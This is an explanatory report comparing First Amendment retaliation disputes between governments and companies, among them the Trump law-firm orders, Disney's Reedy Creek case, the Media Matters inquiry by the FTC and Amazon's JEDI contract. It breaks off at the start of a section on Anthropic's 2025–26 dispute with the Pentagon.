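On 27 March 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders that led to retaliation lawsuits. One penalised WilmerHale, a law firm that had employed Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The other ended collective bargaining across much of the federal government. In an accompanying fact sheet, the White House complained that some unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". WilmerHale won a permanent injunction two months later. The unions won a preliminary injunction in June but lost it on appeal.

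WilmerHale and the unions could both point to a hostile President. But he punished WilmerHale by name and cited the firm's past work as the reason. In his order on unions, he used a power Congress had given presidents in 1978 and cited a reason Congress had approved.

### Orders that named their targets

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey also sued over very similar orders. The orders suspended the lawyers' security clearances, limited their access to federal buildings and officials, and told agencies to review their contracts with the firms. They also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired one of the firms, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports. That requirement threatened the firms' income from private clients, because a company with a large federal contract would have good reason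 to find other lawyers.

The firms had little trouble proving motive, because the President stated his grievances against each firm in the order targeting it. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Jenner & Block had employed Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor on Mueller's team. Susman Godfrey had represented the voting machine maker Dominion in lawsuits over false claims that the 2020 election was rigged. In the WilmerHale case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) also quoted Trump's statement after his election victory that there were "a lot of law firms that we're going to be going after".

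The administration gave other reasons, including an allegation that the firms' diversity programmes discriminated against job applicants. Such discrimination is illegal, but barring a firm's lawyers from federal buildings is an odd remedy for it. Trump had also withdrawn a similar order against another firm, Paul Weiss, within about a week, after it promised $40 million of free legal work for causes he supported. That makes it hard to believe that the firm had been a danger to the country.

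Four judges, two of them appointed by President George W. Bush, struck down the orders in final rulings between 2 May and 27 June 2025. Judge John Bates wrote that the order against Jenner & Block "seeks to chill legal representation the administration doesn't like". Judge Loren AliKhan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, ruling in the last case, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), wrote that every court to consider one of these orders had found "grave constitutional violations" and permanently blocked the whole order.

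The government appealed. On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it was dropping the appeals, but it changed its mind the next day and the court let it continue. Its argument about security clearances is stronger than the rest of its case, because the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that judges should generally leave decisions about clearances to the executive branch. The department argues that revoking clearances is an exercise of the President's constitutional authority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal*. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* reports that the department also asked the court to review each section of the orders separately, so that some could survive even if others were struck down.

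A panel heard the appeal on 14 May 2026. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group said afterwards that the government's best hopes were the security clearances and a dissent from Judge Neomi Rao, the panel's only Trump appointee. If the government won on clearances alone, it could still do considerable damage to a firm whose lawyers handle classified work, even though the motive would be the same as for the sections it had lost.

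### Hostile remarks outside the order

The unions lost on the same-decision defence, even though the White House had published its complaints about them on the day of the order. The 1978 law lets federal employees bargain collectively, but the President may exclude an agency if intelligence, investigation or national security is a primary function of the agency and bargaining there is incompatible with national security. Every president since then except Joe Biden had excluded some offices. Trump's order went further than any before it, covering the State, Justice and Veterans Affairs departments, the Environmental Protection Agency and nearly all of the Defense, Energy and Treasury departments.

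Six unions representing about 800,000 civilian employees sued, saying that Trump was punishing them for criticising his administration and challenging it in court. The fact sheet supported their claim. It referred to "hostile Federal unions", noted that the largest described itself as "fighting back" against Trump, and said that he supported partnerships with "unions who work with him". Judge James Donato relied heavily on the fact sheet when he granted a preliminary injunction.

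The Ninth Circuit cancelled that injunction in *Am. Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Trump* (2026). The judges assumed that the unions had made a basic case of retaliation and turned to the government's defence. They found no hostility to the unions' speech in the order itself. The fact sheet contained hostile lines, but most of it explained how the agencies contributed to national security and how union agreements made it harder to dismiss people for poor performance or misconduct. A memo from the government's personnel office contained similar complaints about the agreements. The judges concluded that Trump would have issued the order even without the unions' criticism.

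According to Government Executive (2026), the unions argued that national security was only a pretext. Their best evidence was the order's list of exceptions, which let police officers, security guards and firefighters in local offices of the excluded agencies keep their bargaining rights, but not staff of the Bureau of Prisons, whom one of the plaintiffs, the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), exclusively represents. The Ninth Circuit answered that a president might have "various reasons" for such distinctions, without naming any, and that it did not have to assume the worst one. A court would probably examine similar evidence more closely if a company used it against a city council, because the Ninth Circuit judges were giving the President extra deference on national security.

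The unions also had a problem that the law firms did not, because they claimed protection partly for filing grievances and negotiating agreements, and the 1978 law expressly lets a president consider how bargaining affects national security. The President was allowed to weigh bargaining but not criticism, and some of the angriest lines in the fact sheet could be read as complaints about both.

The ruling did not end the lawsuit. Judge John Owens agreed with the result but wrote separately to stress that the court had reviewed only a preliminary injunction. Donato had not addressed the factual question of whether the government would have acted anyway. The lawsuit could continue with more evidence, and AFGE said that its claims were "still very much alive". But the delay hurt the unions, because agencies had begun to cancel the unions' agreements by the time the appeals court ruled.

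### Disney and the rule on legislative motive

Disney had at least as much evidence of hostility as the unions did, but it lost without a trial because a statute imposed the penalty.

In March 2022 Florida's legislature passed a law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in the early years of school. Disney, which employs tens of thousands of people in the state, said nothing in public at first, but came out against the bill under pressure from its staff. When Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on 28 March, the company said it wanted the law repealed or struck down.

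Since 1967 Disney World had been in a special district, Reedy Creek, which ran the roads, fire service and utilities, approved buildings and raised its own taxes. Landowners elected its board in proportion to their acreage, so Disney in effect chose all the members. On 22 April 2022, less than four weeks after Disney's statement, DeSantis signed a law to dissolve Reedy Creek and five other old districts. In February 2023, before the dissolution took effect, the legislature decided instead to keep the district, rename it and let the governor appoint its board.

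DeSantis was open about the connection. When he signed the first law, he called Disney's campaign a provocation and said the state would fight back, and he later told the story with some pride in a memoir. He also argued on the merits that no private company should control its own local government. Many people who disliked his methods could agree with that, and other theme parks in Florida had no such arrangement.

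Before the new board took over, the old one signed agreements that gave Disney control over development for decades. The new board declared them void in April 2023, and Disney sued in federal court the same day. Disney eventually narrowed the case to a single retaliation claim.

Judge Allen Winsor dismissed Disney's lawsuit on 31 January 2024. He held that Disney could not sue the governor, who had already appointed the board, because the company had not traced a continuing injury to him. Disney could sue the board members, but that claim failed because legislators' bad motives are not enough for a court to strike down a law on free-speech grounds if the law is constitutional as written.

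The rule comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War. Congress had recently made it a crime to destroy a draft card, and some members had openly expressed anger at protesters. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether Congress had meant to suppress dissent. It reasoned that a remark by one legislator does not reveal why hundreds of others voted for a bill. It also reasoned that if a court struck down a law because of what its supporters had said, they could pass the same law again and choose their words more carefully.

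Judge Winsor was also bound by a 2015 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. An Alabama law had stopped the deduction of union dues from public employees' pay if the union used money for politics, and a teachers' union said the law was revenge for its opposition to the governor. The appeals court held that the union could not challenge a neutral law by questioning legislators' motives.

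Disney replied that the Florida laws were aimed at a single company. Winsor acknowledged that Disney bore most of the burden, but the laws did not name Disney and also applied to other districts or landowners.

The rule has limits, because courts do examine legislative purpose when somebody alleges discrimination by race or religion. They may also be suspicious of a law that is general in form but falls on a few speakers. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on advertising in newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Twelve of the thirteen papers it applied to had opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. A special tax on newspapers burdens publishing directly, while changing how a district chooses its board does not, although Disney could argue that its position was similar.

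In practice, a company can more easily sue an executive who punishes a critic than a legislature that does the same thing at the executive's request. The three commissioners who ended Keen Umbehr's trash contract in Kansas had to answer for their motives because their decision concerned one contractor. If the Kansas legislature had abolished all contracts of that type, Umbehr's case would have been much weaker, even if every legislator had disliked his newspaper column.

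Disney appealed, but in March 2024 it settled a separate dispute with the board in state court, accepting that the old agreements were void, and put its federal appeal on hold. In June the board approved a fifteen-year development plan under which Disney could invest up to $17 billion, and the company dropped the appeal. Disney never got back its power to choose the board, and no higher court reviewed Winsor's ruling.

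### A statute that asks about a company's position

A law can be easier to challenge if it mentions the disfavoured position in its text, because the challenger then doesn't have to prove what the legislators were thinking. Texas passed such a law, Senate Bill 13, in 2021. It requires state pension funds to sell their holdings in financial firms that "boycott" energy companies, with some exceptions. Most companies that want a public contract worth at least $100,000 must also state in writing that they do not and will not boycott energy companies.

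The definition of a boycott is broad, covering any action, taken "without an ordinary business purpose", that is meant to penalise a company or limit dealings with it because it works in fossil fuels and has not promised to go beyond what environmental law requires. In August 2022 Glenn Hegar, the state comptroller, published a list of ten financial firms, including BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. His office had considered, among other things, whether firms had joined climate alliances or made public pledges. In March 2024 a state fund that supports public schools announced it was withdrawing $8.5 billion from BlackRock. Hegar took BlackRock off the list in June 2025, after it left a large climate alliance.

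The American Sustainable Business Council, a trade group whose members include investment firms with climate policies, challenged the law in federal court in August 2024. It argued that Texas was penalising companies for what they said about fossil fuels and for the groups they joined, and that the definition was too vague for a company to know what it could safely say. The best argument for the law is that Texas may choose its own suppliers and fund managers, and that refusing to do business with somebody is conduct rather than speech.

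Arkansas has already won with that argument. Since 2017 it has required many public contractors either to certify that they do not boycott Israel or to cut their prices by a fifth. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper that carried advertising for a public college, had never taken part in such a boycott but refused to sign. In 2022 the full Eighth Circuit upheld the law in *Arkansas Times v. Waldrip*. The court reasoned that a decision not to buy something conveys no message unless the buyer explains it, and that the newspaper remained free to criticise Israel. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

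The *Waldrip* reasoning would help Texas if Senate Bill 13 covered only refusals to lend, invest or buy. It helps less when the state uses a firm's pledges and memberships to decide whether to put it on the list. If a bank publishes a pledge about coal but keeps lending to coal mines, its case is mainly about speech, unlike that of a bank that quietly stops lending to them.

### An investigation as the penalty

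In the cases discussed so far, the government took something away from its critic. Media Matters for America, a left-leaning non-profit that monitors the news media, persuaded judges that an investigation can be a penalty even before investigators find anything or impose a fine.

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that large companies' advertisements were appearing beside antisemitic posts on X, the social media platform, and that its owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several advertisers suspended their spending. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued Media Matters within days. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records, but federal courts blocked both demands, finding that they were probably retaliatory.

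In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also sent the group a demand for information. The sixteen-page demand covered twenty categories, including the group's budgets, methods for evaluating news sources, and communications about other organisations that track misinformation. The FTC wanted to know whether critics of X had illegally organised an advertising boycott.

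The FTC can enforce such a demand only by going to court, and the recipient normally has to wait until then to raise its objections before a judge. Media Matters argued that it was already suffering harm and that the FTC might never go to court. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan agreed and issued a preliminary injunction in August 2025. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that monitors agency power, called it "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block an agency's demand before the agency had tried to enforce it.

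The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) lists sworn statements from the group's staff about the harm it suffered. They said that some partner organisations had stopped communicating with the group, that fewer invited it to join campaigns, and that any article mentioning the FTC needed extra editing. They also said the group had decided not to report on the conditions that the FTC placed on a merger between two advertising companies, Omnicom and IPG. Arguments about chilling effects rarely include a specific story that a publisher says it held back. This evidence comes from the party that wanted the injunction, but the FTC did not dispute it at that stage, except to say that Media Matters had brought the harm on itself.

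Media Matters relied on circumstantial evidence of motive, as it had no document in which an FTC official wrote that the demand was revenge. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had written while seeking the job that he would stand up to "the radical left" and investigate advertiser boycotts. He had since hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth". The demand was very broad and asked for material from the group's litigation with X. The FTC had also left out the legally required explanation of what violation it was investigating. It added one seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

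In October 2025, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one not to suspend the injunction. The majority stressed that its decision was preliminary and depended on an unusual set of facts. It also noted that the FTC had not raised the same-decision defence, which would have meant arguing that it would have investigated Media Matters anyway. The FTC had sent demands to sixteen other organisations in the same inquiry, which might have supported that defence, but it had not shown that those demands were equally sweeping.

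Judge Justin Walker dissented. He read Ferguson's remarks as a plan to enforce competition law against people who organised boycotts of platforms they disliked. He pointed out that the article was eighteen months old and did not mention the FTC, and that no decision-maker at the agency had said anything about Media Matters before the investigation began. These points are fair and would have mattered more at a trial. The majority answered that hostile advisers and staff can influence a decision they do not formally make.

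In April 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel harshly questioned the FTC's lawyer, according to *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026). Three days later, before any trial, the agency withdrew its demand to Media Matters. It also dropped similar demands to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk that sites publish disinformation. The agency attributed the decision to a settlement of related claims against advertising companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

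Media Matters suspected that the FTC wanted to avoid losing the appeal, but accepted a deal in May. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the FTC confirmed that the group was not a target of any investigation and agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. Media Matters called the outcome a total victory. The result was good for the group, but no court made a final finding of retaliation.

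The same withdrawal ended the FTC's demand for NewsGuard's records, but NewsGuard gained less from it. The company had already given the FTC more than 41,000 pages. The settlement also bars the three advertising agencies that signed it from directing clients' money according to views about news sites' accuracy or journalistic standards, unless the client explicitly asks. NewsGuard sells ratings of those qualities, and the agencies are among the businesses most likely to use them.

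Companies may find it easier to bring this kind of case in future. Just before Media Matters settled, the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre that was fighting a subpoena. The centre, like the left-leaning Media Matters, regarded its investigators as political opponents. Dreid (2026), in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*, reported Media Matters' view that the decision supported its right to sue before the FTC tried to enforce its demand.

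### A contract that went to a competitor

Amazon's lawsuit over the Pentagon's JEDI contract is the closest of these disputes to an AI company's position, since it involved a technology supplier, a military customer and a President who disliked the supplier's founder. The case ended before any court decided whether that dislike had affected the contract award.

JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, was to be a single cloud computing system for the armed forces, built under a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Many people in the industry expected Amazon to win the contract, but in October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft. Amazon sued the next month in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over federal contracts. Amazon said that the evaluators had made serious mistakes and that President Trump had pressured the Pentagon because he hated Jeff Bezos, who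 then ran the company.

Coverage in the *Washington Post* had angered Trump. Bezos owned the newspaper personally, not through Amazon, but Trump often attacked it and the company together. In July 2019 he said publicly that he was looking seriously at the contract after hearing complaints about it. A former speechwriter for Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, wrote in a book that Trump had told Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of the chance to bid, and that Mattis had not done so. Even if all of this was true, Amazon still had to connect it to the officials who compared the bids.

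The Pentagon's inspector general looked for that connection and published a report in April 2020. The officials who evaluated the bids said nobody had pressured them, and many did not know what the White House thought of the companies. But the inspector general could not rule out interference at a higher level, because the White House claimed privilege over presidential communications and senior officials declined to answer some questions.

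Amazon also faced a harder legal test than a company with an ordinary retaliation claim. Courts presume that contracting officials act in good faith and, in contract disputes, have usually required clear and convincing evidence to overcome that presumption. The mistakes in the evaluation were much easier to prove. In February 2020 Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith halted work on the contract because the Pentagon had probably misjudged one part of Microsoft's proposal, on data storage. She did not need to discuss Trump. The Pentagon reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again in September.

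In January 2021 the Pentagon told Congress that if the judge let the claims of bias continue, the litigation might last so long that it would have to reconsider the whole project. In April she let them continue. In July the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying its needs had changed and the contract no longer met them. With no contract left to fight over, Amazon's lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the claims of bias were true.

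In December 2022 the Pentagon divided the replacement cloud programme, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, a much better outcome for Amazon. Amazon won a share because a procurement error had stopped work on the original contract, and because the military needed a cloud system before the courts could settle the dispute over the President's motives. A supplier of something less urgent would have had less bargaining power.

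### What separated the wins from the losses

| Who sued | Form of the penalty | Where the hostility appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four law firms | Executive orders naming each firm | In the orders | Won in the district courts; the government appealed |
| Media Matters | FTC demand for records | In remarks by the chairman and people around him | Won a preliminary injunction; the FTC withdrew |
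| Federal unions | Executive order covering many agencies | In a fact sheet published with the order | Lost the preliminary injunction on appeal |
| Disney | State laws on special districts | In the governor's speeches and memoir | Lost in the district court, then settled |
| Amazon | Contract awarded to Microsoft | In the President's public and reported remarks | No ruling on motive; the Pentagon cancelled the contract |

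All five had evidence that somebody powerful disliked them, so hostility alone does not explain who won. The winners could show that the government had no convincing lawful reason when it acted. The law-firm orders cited the firms' clients and former colleagues as reasons, and the FTC gave Media Matters no specific reason until after the lawsuit began. In the unions' case, the government had a reason that Congress had expressly allowed, and recorded it on the day of the order. In Disney's case, the judge would not look beyond the text of the laws.

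Being the only target also helped plaintiffs. An order against one named firm raises the question of what that firm did, while a rule that covers dozens of agencies or several districts has other possible explanations. Officials therefore have a reason to make their orders broad and say little about their motives. If the President had ordered a review of the clearances of every large law firm and kept his opinions of Perkins Coie to himself, the firm might have suffered much the same harm with far less chance of proving why.

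Five prominent disputes cannot show how often such claims succeed. Companies with weak evidence seldom sue, and two of the rulings were only preliminary. The legal result also did not always match the commercial one. Disney lost in court but then got its development plan, and Amazon got a share of the replacement contract without proving its allegations about the President.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon resembled the cases at both ends of the table. Officials attacked the company by name, as Trump had attacked the law firms, but they also had a security statute to rely on, as the government did in the unions' case.

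## What happened where companies did not sue, or could not?

A company with a good retaliation claim may still decide not to sue. Lawsuits take years, and the company will probably need something from the same officials within months. In September 2025 the Yale School of Management surveyed 70 executives at a private gathering in Washington. Most said that President Trump's policies had harmed their businesses, but business leaders were saying little in public because they feared retribution, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025). Executives with that fear are also unlikely to sue.

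Other companies have little to sue over, because officials refused, or only threatened to refuse, a favour they were free to deny. In some countries, a company cannot expect a court to protect it from the government. Disputes that stay out of court also leave less evidence of motive, since nobody has to hand over emails or testify under oath.

### Favours from a legislature

In February 2018, Georgia's legislature was about to exempt jet fuel from state sales tax. The exemption would have saved airlines about $50 million a year, $40 million of it for Delta Air Lines, according to Business Insider's *Georgia lawmakers voted to block a $40 million tax break for Delta*. Delta was the state's largest private employer and had lobbied for the exemption since 2017. After the Parkland school shooting, Delta ended a discount for NRA members, saying it wanted to stay neutral in the gun debate.

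Lieutenant Governor Casey Cagle, who presided over the state Senate and was running for governor, promised on Twitter on 26 February to "kill any tax legislation that benefits @Delta" unless the airline restored its relationship with the NRA. Two days later a Senate committee cut the exemption from a larger tax bill, and on 1 March both chambers passed the bill without it. House Speaker David Ralston said he hoped Delta was "better at flying airplanes than timing PR announcements" (MPR News, *Georgia lawmakers punish Delta over NRA feud*, 2018).

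The exemption almost certainly failed in March because of the quarrel over the NRA. Besides Cagle's threat and Ralston's remark, the evidence is that the proposal had been largely uncontroversial until Delta's announcement, and that the same legislature approved the tax break by a wide margin in November. There were also respectable reasons to vote against it. It was a subsidy for a very profitable company, and the legislature had already repealed an earlier version in 2015. Brian Kemp, another candidate for governor, objected that it put special interests ahead of hardworking Georgians, according to The Intercept (2018).

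Delta would still have had trouble in court. In *Casey Cagle's tweet on Delta, the NRA and tax breaks*, Valverde (2018) asked several law professors about a possible First Amendment claim. Some thought that Delta had expressed a view by cutting its ties with the NRA, and that Georgia could not punish it for that. Eugene Volokh of UCLA said that a state may not be able to retaliate for a company's speech but may retaliate for its commercial conduct, "such as the termination of a discount". Delta also did not yet have an exemption to lose. ThinkProgress noted that a judge cannot easily tell whether a bill would have passed if one official had not blocked it for a bad reason. And Georgia is in the Eleventh Circuit, where Disney later lost under the rule against examining legislators' motives.

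Lobbying worked better. Delta had hired the former executive counsel of Governor Nathan Deal and, later, a firm that employed Ralston's son, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Calling it a ‘tax cut’ helped jet-fuel measure clear Ga. Legislature*. The governors of New York and Virginia were also publicly inviting the airline to move its headquarters. Deal suspended the state jet-fuel tax by executive order from 1 August, five months after the vote, when a lawsuit would barely have started. The legislature extended the suspension in November.

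The tax break came up again in March 2021, when Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, called Georgia's new voting law "unacceptable" and "based on a lie". Within hours the state House voted along party lines to end the break, and Ralston acknowledged that the vote was a reprimand, according to Fox Business' *Georgia House votes to strip Delta of tax break*. A repeal proposal already existed in December 2020, when the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Fiscal Note for House Bill (LC 43 1712)* (2020) estimated that it would raise between $34.6 million and $50.8 million in its first year. But the earlier proposal does not explain why the House added the repeal to a bill in the last hour of its session, on the day Bastian spoke.

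Delta's legal position was better than in 2018, because it already had the benefit and had angered the legislators only by speaking. But WABE's *Georgia Executives Come Out Against New Voting Law* reported that the Senate adjourned without approving the repeal, so Delta had no penalty to challenge.

Major League Baseball faced a similar threat over the same voting law. The law shortened the period for requesting absentee ballots and added identification requirements, and critics said it would make voting harder, especially for Black citizens. In April 2021 the league moved its All-Star Game from Atlanta to Denver. Less than two weeks later, five Republican senators introduced a bill to end baseball's exemption from antitrust law. No other major American sport has this exemption, which dates from 1922, when the Supreme Court decided that baseball games were a matter for the individual states.

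Senator Ted Cruz linked the bill to the league's decision. He told reporters that if the league was going to "play partisan enforcer", it should not expect "special goodies from Washington" (The Texas Tribune, 2021). Senator Mike Lee, the lead sponsor, argued mainly that the exemption had no basis in any statute and let teams hold down wages and divide up markets.

The move to Denver clearly prompted the 2021 bill, but at least one of its sponsors, Lee, probably wanted to end the exemption anyway. ProMarket (2021) wrote that there were good arguments for ending it, but that the senators' anger was not one of them. In 2022 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent who had no quarrel with the league over Georgia, introduced his own bill to end the exemption. In November 2025, long after the dispute had faded, Lee and the Democrat Cory Booker asked the Supreme Court to overturn it (Office of Senator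 Mike Lee, *Senator Mike Lee Leads Amicus Brief*, 2025). The Court declined to take the case in March 2026.

The bill never left committee. Even if it had passed, the league would have struggled to argue that being treated like basketball and football was a punishment. The senators lost almost nothing by making the threat, and any Congress can renew it.

### A refusal made in secret

The claim that the telephone company Qwest lost federal contracts for refusing to help with surveillance comes mostly from Joseph Nacchio, its former chief executive, who was trying to overturn his conviction for insider trading. In April 2007 a jury in Denver found him guilty on 19 counts for selling shares while he knew that the company's finances were worse than investors believed. Nacchio said that he had been honestly optimistic because he expected large secret contracts from the National Security Agency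 (NSA).

In court filings unsealed in October 2007, former Qwest chief executive Joseph Nacchio said the NSA had asked the company for customers' calling records at a meeting on 27 February 2001. He refused, and Qwest then lost work from the NSA and other agencies, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007). The government had redacted the details of the request. Qwest's top lawyer had considered the request illegal, and one of the disputed contracts was worth $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*.

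Prosecutors answered with documents showing that Qwest was a subcontractor on a $2 billion NSA deal awarded in the summer of 2001, months after the meeting. That is hard to reconcile with a general ban on Qwest, although Fierce Telecom's *Nacchio contract claim contradicted* noted that nobody had disclosed how much Qwest earned from the deal. The jury never heard Nacchio's account, but it might not have changed the verdict, since the contracts do not seem to have been large enough to explain his optimism, according to Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction*.

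The blog emptywheel (2007) reviewed the available filings and found that nobody seemed to dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's lawyer thought illegal, but that it was unclear whether Qwest lost business because it refused. Nacchio's supporters tend to treat these two questions as one. The evidence for retaliation is therefore weak, and it is quite possible that Qwest lost the work for an ordinary commercial or technical reason.

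Even if Nacchio was right, Qwest is an imperfect precedent for a company punished over a public position, because it refused in private. It could not easily have told its shareholders why it lost the contracts, let alone brought a lawsuit that depended on classified documents. Anthropic announced its refusal publicly, and officials replied on social media, so its lawyers had far more evidence they could use.

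### Regulators and courts abroad

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he controlled, was due to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November. The $35 billion sale would have been the world's largest initial public offering. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two senior executives, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Ant then suspended the Hong Kong listing.

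The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* cited the meeting with regulators and a change in the rules for financial technology, and said that Ant might no longer meet the requirements for listing or disclosure. It did not mention the speech. Draft rules published on 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks, whereas Ant kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books. *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020) also reported a warning that Ant would face tighter restrictions on capital. Investors had ordered shares in a business that might soon be much less profitable, and a careful exchange could have stopped the sale for that reason alone.

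The regulators' timing is harder to explain. Officials had known about Ant's lending for years, yet they let the offering get to within three days of trading. Anne Stevenson-Yang, an investment researcher quoted by Fortune (2020), thought they were "telling Jack Ma what his place is". Both explanations are probably partly right. Regulators are very unlikely to have invented their worries about Ant's lending in the nine days after the speech, but the speech may well have determined when they acted and how publicly.

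The later fines are weaker evidence of retaliation. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for stopping merchants from selling on rival platforms. In July 2023 financial regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion) for breaking rules on corporate governance, consumer protection and money laundering, among others. But Ma's speech cannot explain why the authorities also fined Meituan, a food delivery company, for the same kind of exclusive dealing as Alibaba, or why they fined Tencent's payments arm, Ant's main rival, on the same day as Ant.

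Ant had no realistic way to challenge the suspension. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, and the company needed the same regulators to approve its restructuring and any future listing.

Turkey's Doğan group did sue and won some of its cases, but still ended up weaker. Doğan owned more than half of the country's newspapers and two large television channels, and its outlets often criticised the government. From September 2008 the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, repeatedly asked his supporters to boycott its papers. In February 2009 the tax authorities fined it about $490 million over the sale of a stake in its television business to the German publisher Axel Springer. In September they imposed a second penalty of 3.75 billion lira (€1.74 billion) after examining its tax records for 2005 to 2007, according to IPI's *Second massive fine in six months against media group*. The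 World (2017) reported that the second penalty equalled the value of the entire company.

Erdoğan said the case concerned tax evasion and had nothing to do with press freedom. The first fine did raise a real technical question, because the tax office dated the share sale to 2006 and the company dated it to 2007. Daloğlu acknowledged that the facts were unclear, but observed that the tax investigation had begun only weeks after a court case to ban Erdoğan's party opened.

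Trend's *Dogan Yayin wins court ruling over Axel Springer sale* (2010) reported that a tax court had cancelled the first fine early that year. Turkey's highest administrative court later upheld that decision. The cancellation, the size of the second fine and Erdoğan's boycott calls make a fairly strong circumstantial case for retaliation, stronger than the one for Ant, but no published order shows that he directed the inspectors.

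After the failed coup of July 2016, Hürriyet Daily News' *$4.5 billion tax conspiracy by Gülenists against Doğan Group* gave a different explanation. It blamed inspectors linked to the Gülen movement, the religious network that the government accused of organising the coup, and did not mention the prime minister's boycott. The state had dismissed two of the inspectors over links to the movement. Doğan owned the newspaper at the time, and the story let both the company and the government blame a common enemy.

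While the larger case continued, Doğan put assets up for sale. The government eventually forgave most of the penalty after negotiations, according to a press-freedom statement archived by UNHCR. Doğan's court victories came too slowly to help it much. The group sold some holdings to pro-government figures (CPJ 2016), and in 2018 it sold its remaining newspapers and channels to a conglomerate close to Erdoğan.

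### What a quarrel costs

American contractors have independent courts, but using the remedies available to them may still hurt their business. *Choose Your Battles Wisely* (Canayaz, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2018) studied bid protests, which are formal complaints that an agency broke the rules when it awarded a contract. It used records of all the protests filed with the Government Accountability Office between 2005 and 2016 and compared companies that had protested against the same contract. In the paper's 2019 draft, a company whose protest succeeded was 68% less likely to win contracts from that agency over the next four years. Its sales and workforce also grew more slowly.

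That estimate depends on an unusual method. In a simple comparison, companies with successful protests won more contracts afterwards, perhaps because well-run companies are better at both protesting and bidding. The researchers therefore used power cuts near companies' headquarters. A company has about ten days to file a protest, and one that loses electricity near the deadline is less likely to file a good one, so luck partly determines whose protest succeeds. The method works only if the power cuts had no other effect on later contracts. The researchers checked satellite images for lasting damage and found none. The version Canayaz and colleagues published in 2025 again reported fewer and less valuable contracts, and more cancellations.

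Officials might resent a lawsuit accusing them of violating the Constitution more than a bid protest, which is a routine complaint about procedure. But they sometimes still need the company that sues, as they did with Amazon after the JEDI case.

Evidence on whether a company's politics generally affect its federal contracts is mixed. *Ideological Customer Capital* (Dou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines federal contract records with data on companies' political leanings and uses a model of bidding to estimate how much those leanings affected contract income. In office management, companies one standard deviation less aligned with the purchasing agency earned about 9% less than the median firm. In transport and logistics, they earned about 19% more. The effect was much smaller in information technology, the industry closest to AI. These figures describe long-standing political leanings, and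 an open fight with a president could cost a company far more.

In *Under his thumb*, Brans and Scholtens found that companies' market value fell after Trump named them in strongly negative tweets, while supportive tweets made no significant difference. The losses may be temporary, since share prices recovered within a few trading days in an earlier sample of 48 tweets about named companies, from November 2016 to December 2017.

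## How did AI companies' safety positions lead to official penalties?

For much of 2025, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the Trump administration about AI policy while federal agencies kept using its products. The penalties came only in February 2026, after the company had refused a contract term and publicly explained why. Both sides rely on that sequence. The government can say that it tolerated the company's opinions for a year and acted when the contract talks failed. Anthropic can answer that its limits on military use had existed even longer, and that officials acted once the dispute over them became public.

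### State laws and chip exports

The dispute began with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress had attached to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticised the ban in *The New York Times* in June 2025 as "far too blunt an instrument". According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he sympathised with its aim of sparing companies a patchwork of inconsistent state laws but objected that Congress had no national plan to replace them. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. In July, the month after the article, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its agreement worth up to $200 million.

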